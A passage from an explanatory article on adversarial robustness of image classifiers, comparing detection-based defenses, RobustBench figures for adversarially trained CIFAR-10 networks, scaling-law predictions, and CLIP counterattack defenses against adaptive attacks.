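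Re-attack rectification saves time by correcting only flagged images, but the detector still has to examine every image, and clean ones take longer. With BIM on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues' detector averaged 65 model queries for a clean image and 14 for an adversarial one. They suggest capping the number of steps and accepting any image that reaches the cap.

### What a better-trained model achieves without a search

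A defender with spare computing power could use a larger or better-trained model instead. The table compares four adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using figures that RobustBench listed in April 2026.

| Network | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
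| Best of the same size, 2024 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| Best overall, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two networks in the middle rows have the same architecture, so they take about the same time per image. Better training, which included 20 million synthetic images, raised robust accuracy by 8.2 points and clean accuracy by 2.5. Adversarial pNML, which computes a gradient for every label, reached 66.4% on the 2019 network under its developers' own adaptive attack. The 2024 network scores higher without this step, even though it was tested against a stronger attack.

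The best overall network is deeper and wider. Computation grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so this network uses about nine times as much computation per image as the two smaller ones. That is close to the computation for the anti-adversary layer, which added no robustness. A variant of the network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack with BPDA lowers this to 73.10%, so the variant now ranks second.

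Progress on static models has also slowed, and the April 2026 list has no entries from 2025 or 2026. The best network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much developers scale up training. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels.

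Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, the best network on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy at 8/255. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

Few defenders can train at that scale, and CLIP has no equally good robust replacement. When attackers don't know about the counterattack, ordinary CLIP using it is more robust at 1/255 and more accurate on clean images than the best fine-tuned version that Xing and colleagues tested. The counterattack offers little protection against attackers who know about it, as Su and Balogh's adaptive attack showed at 4/255.
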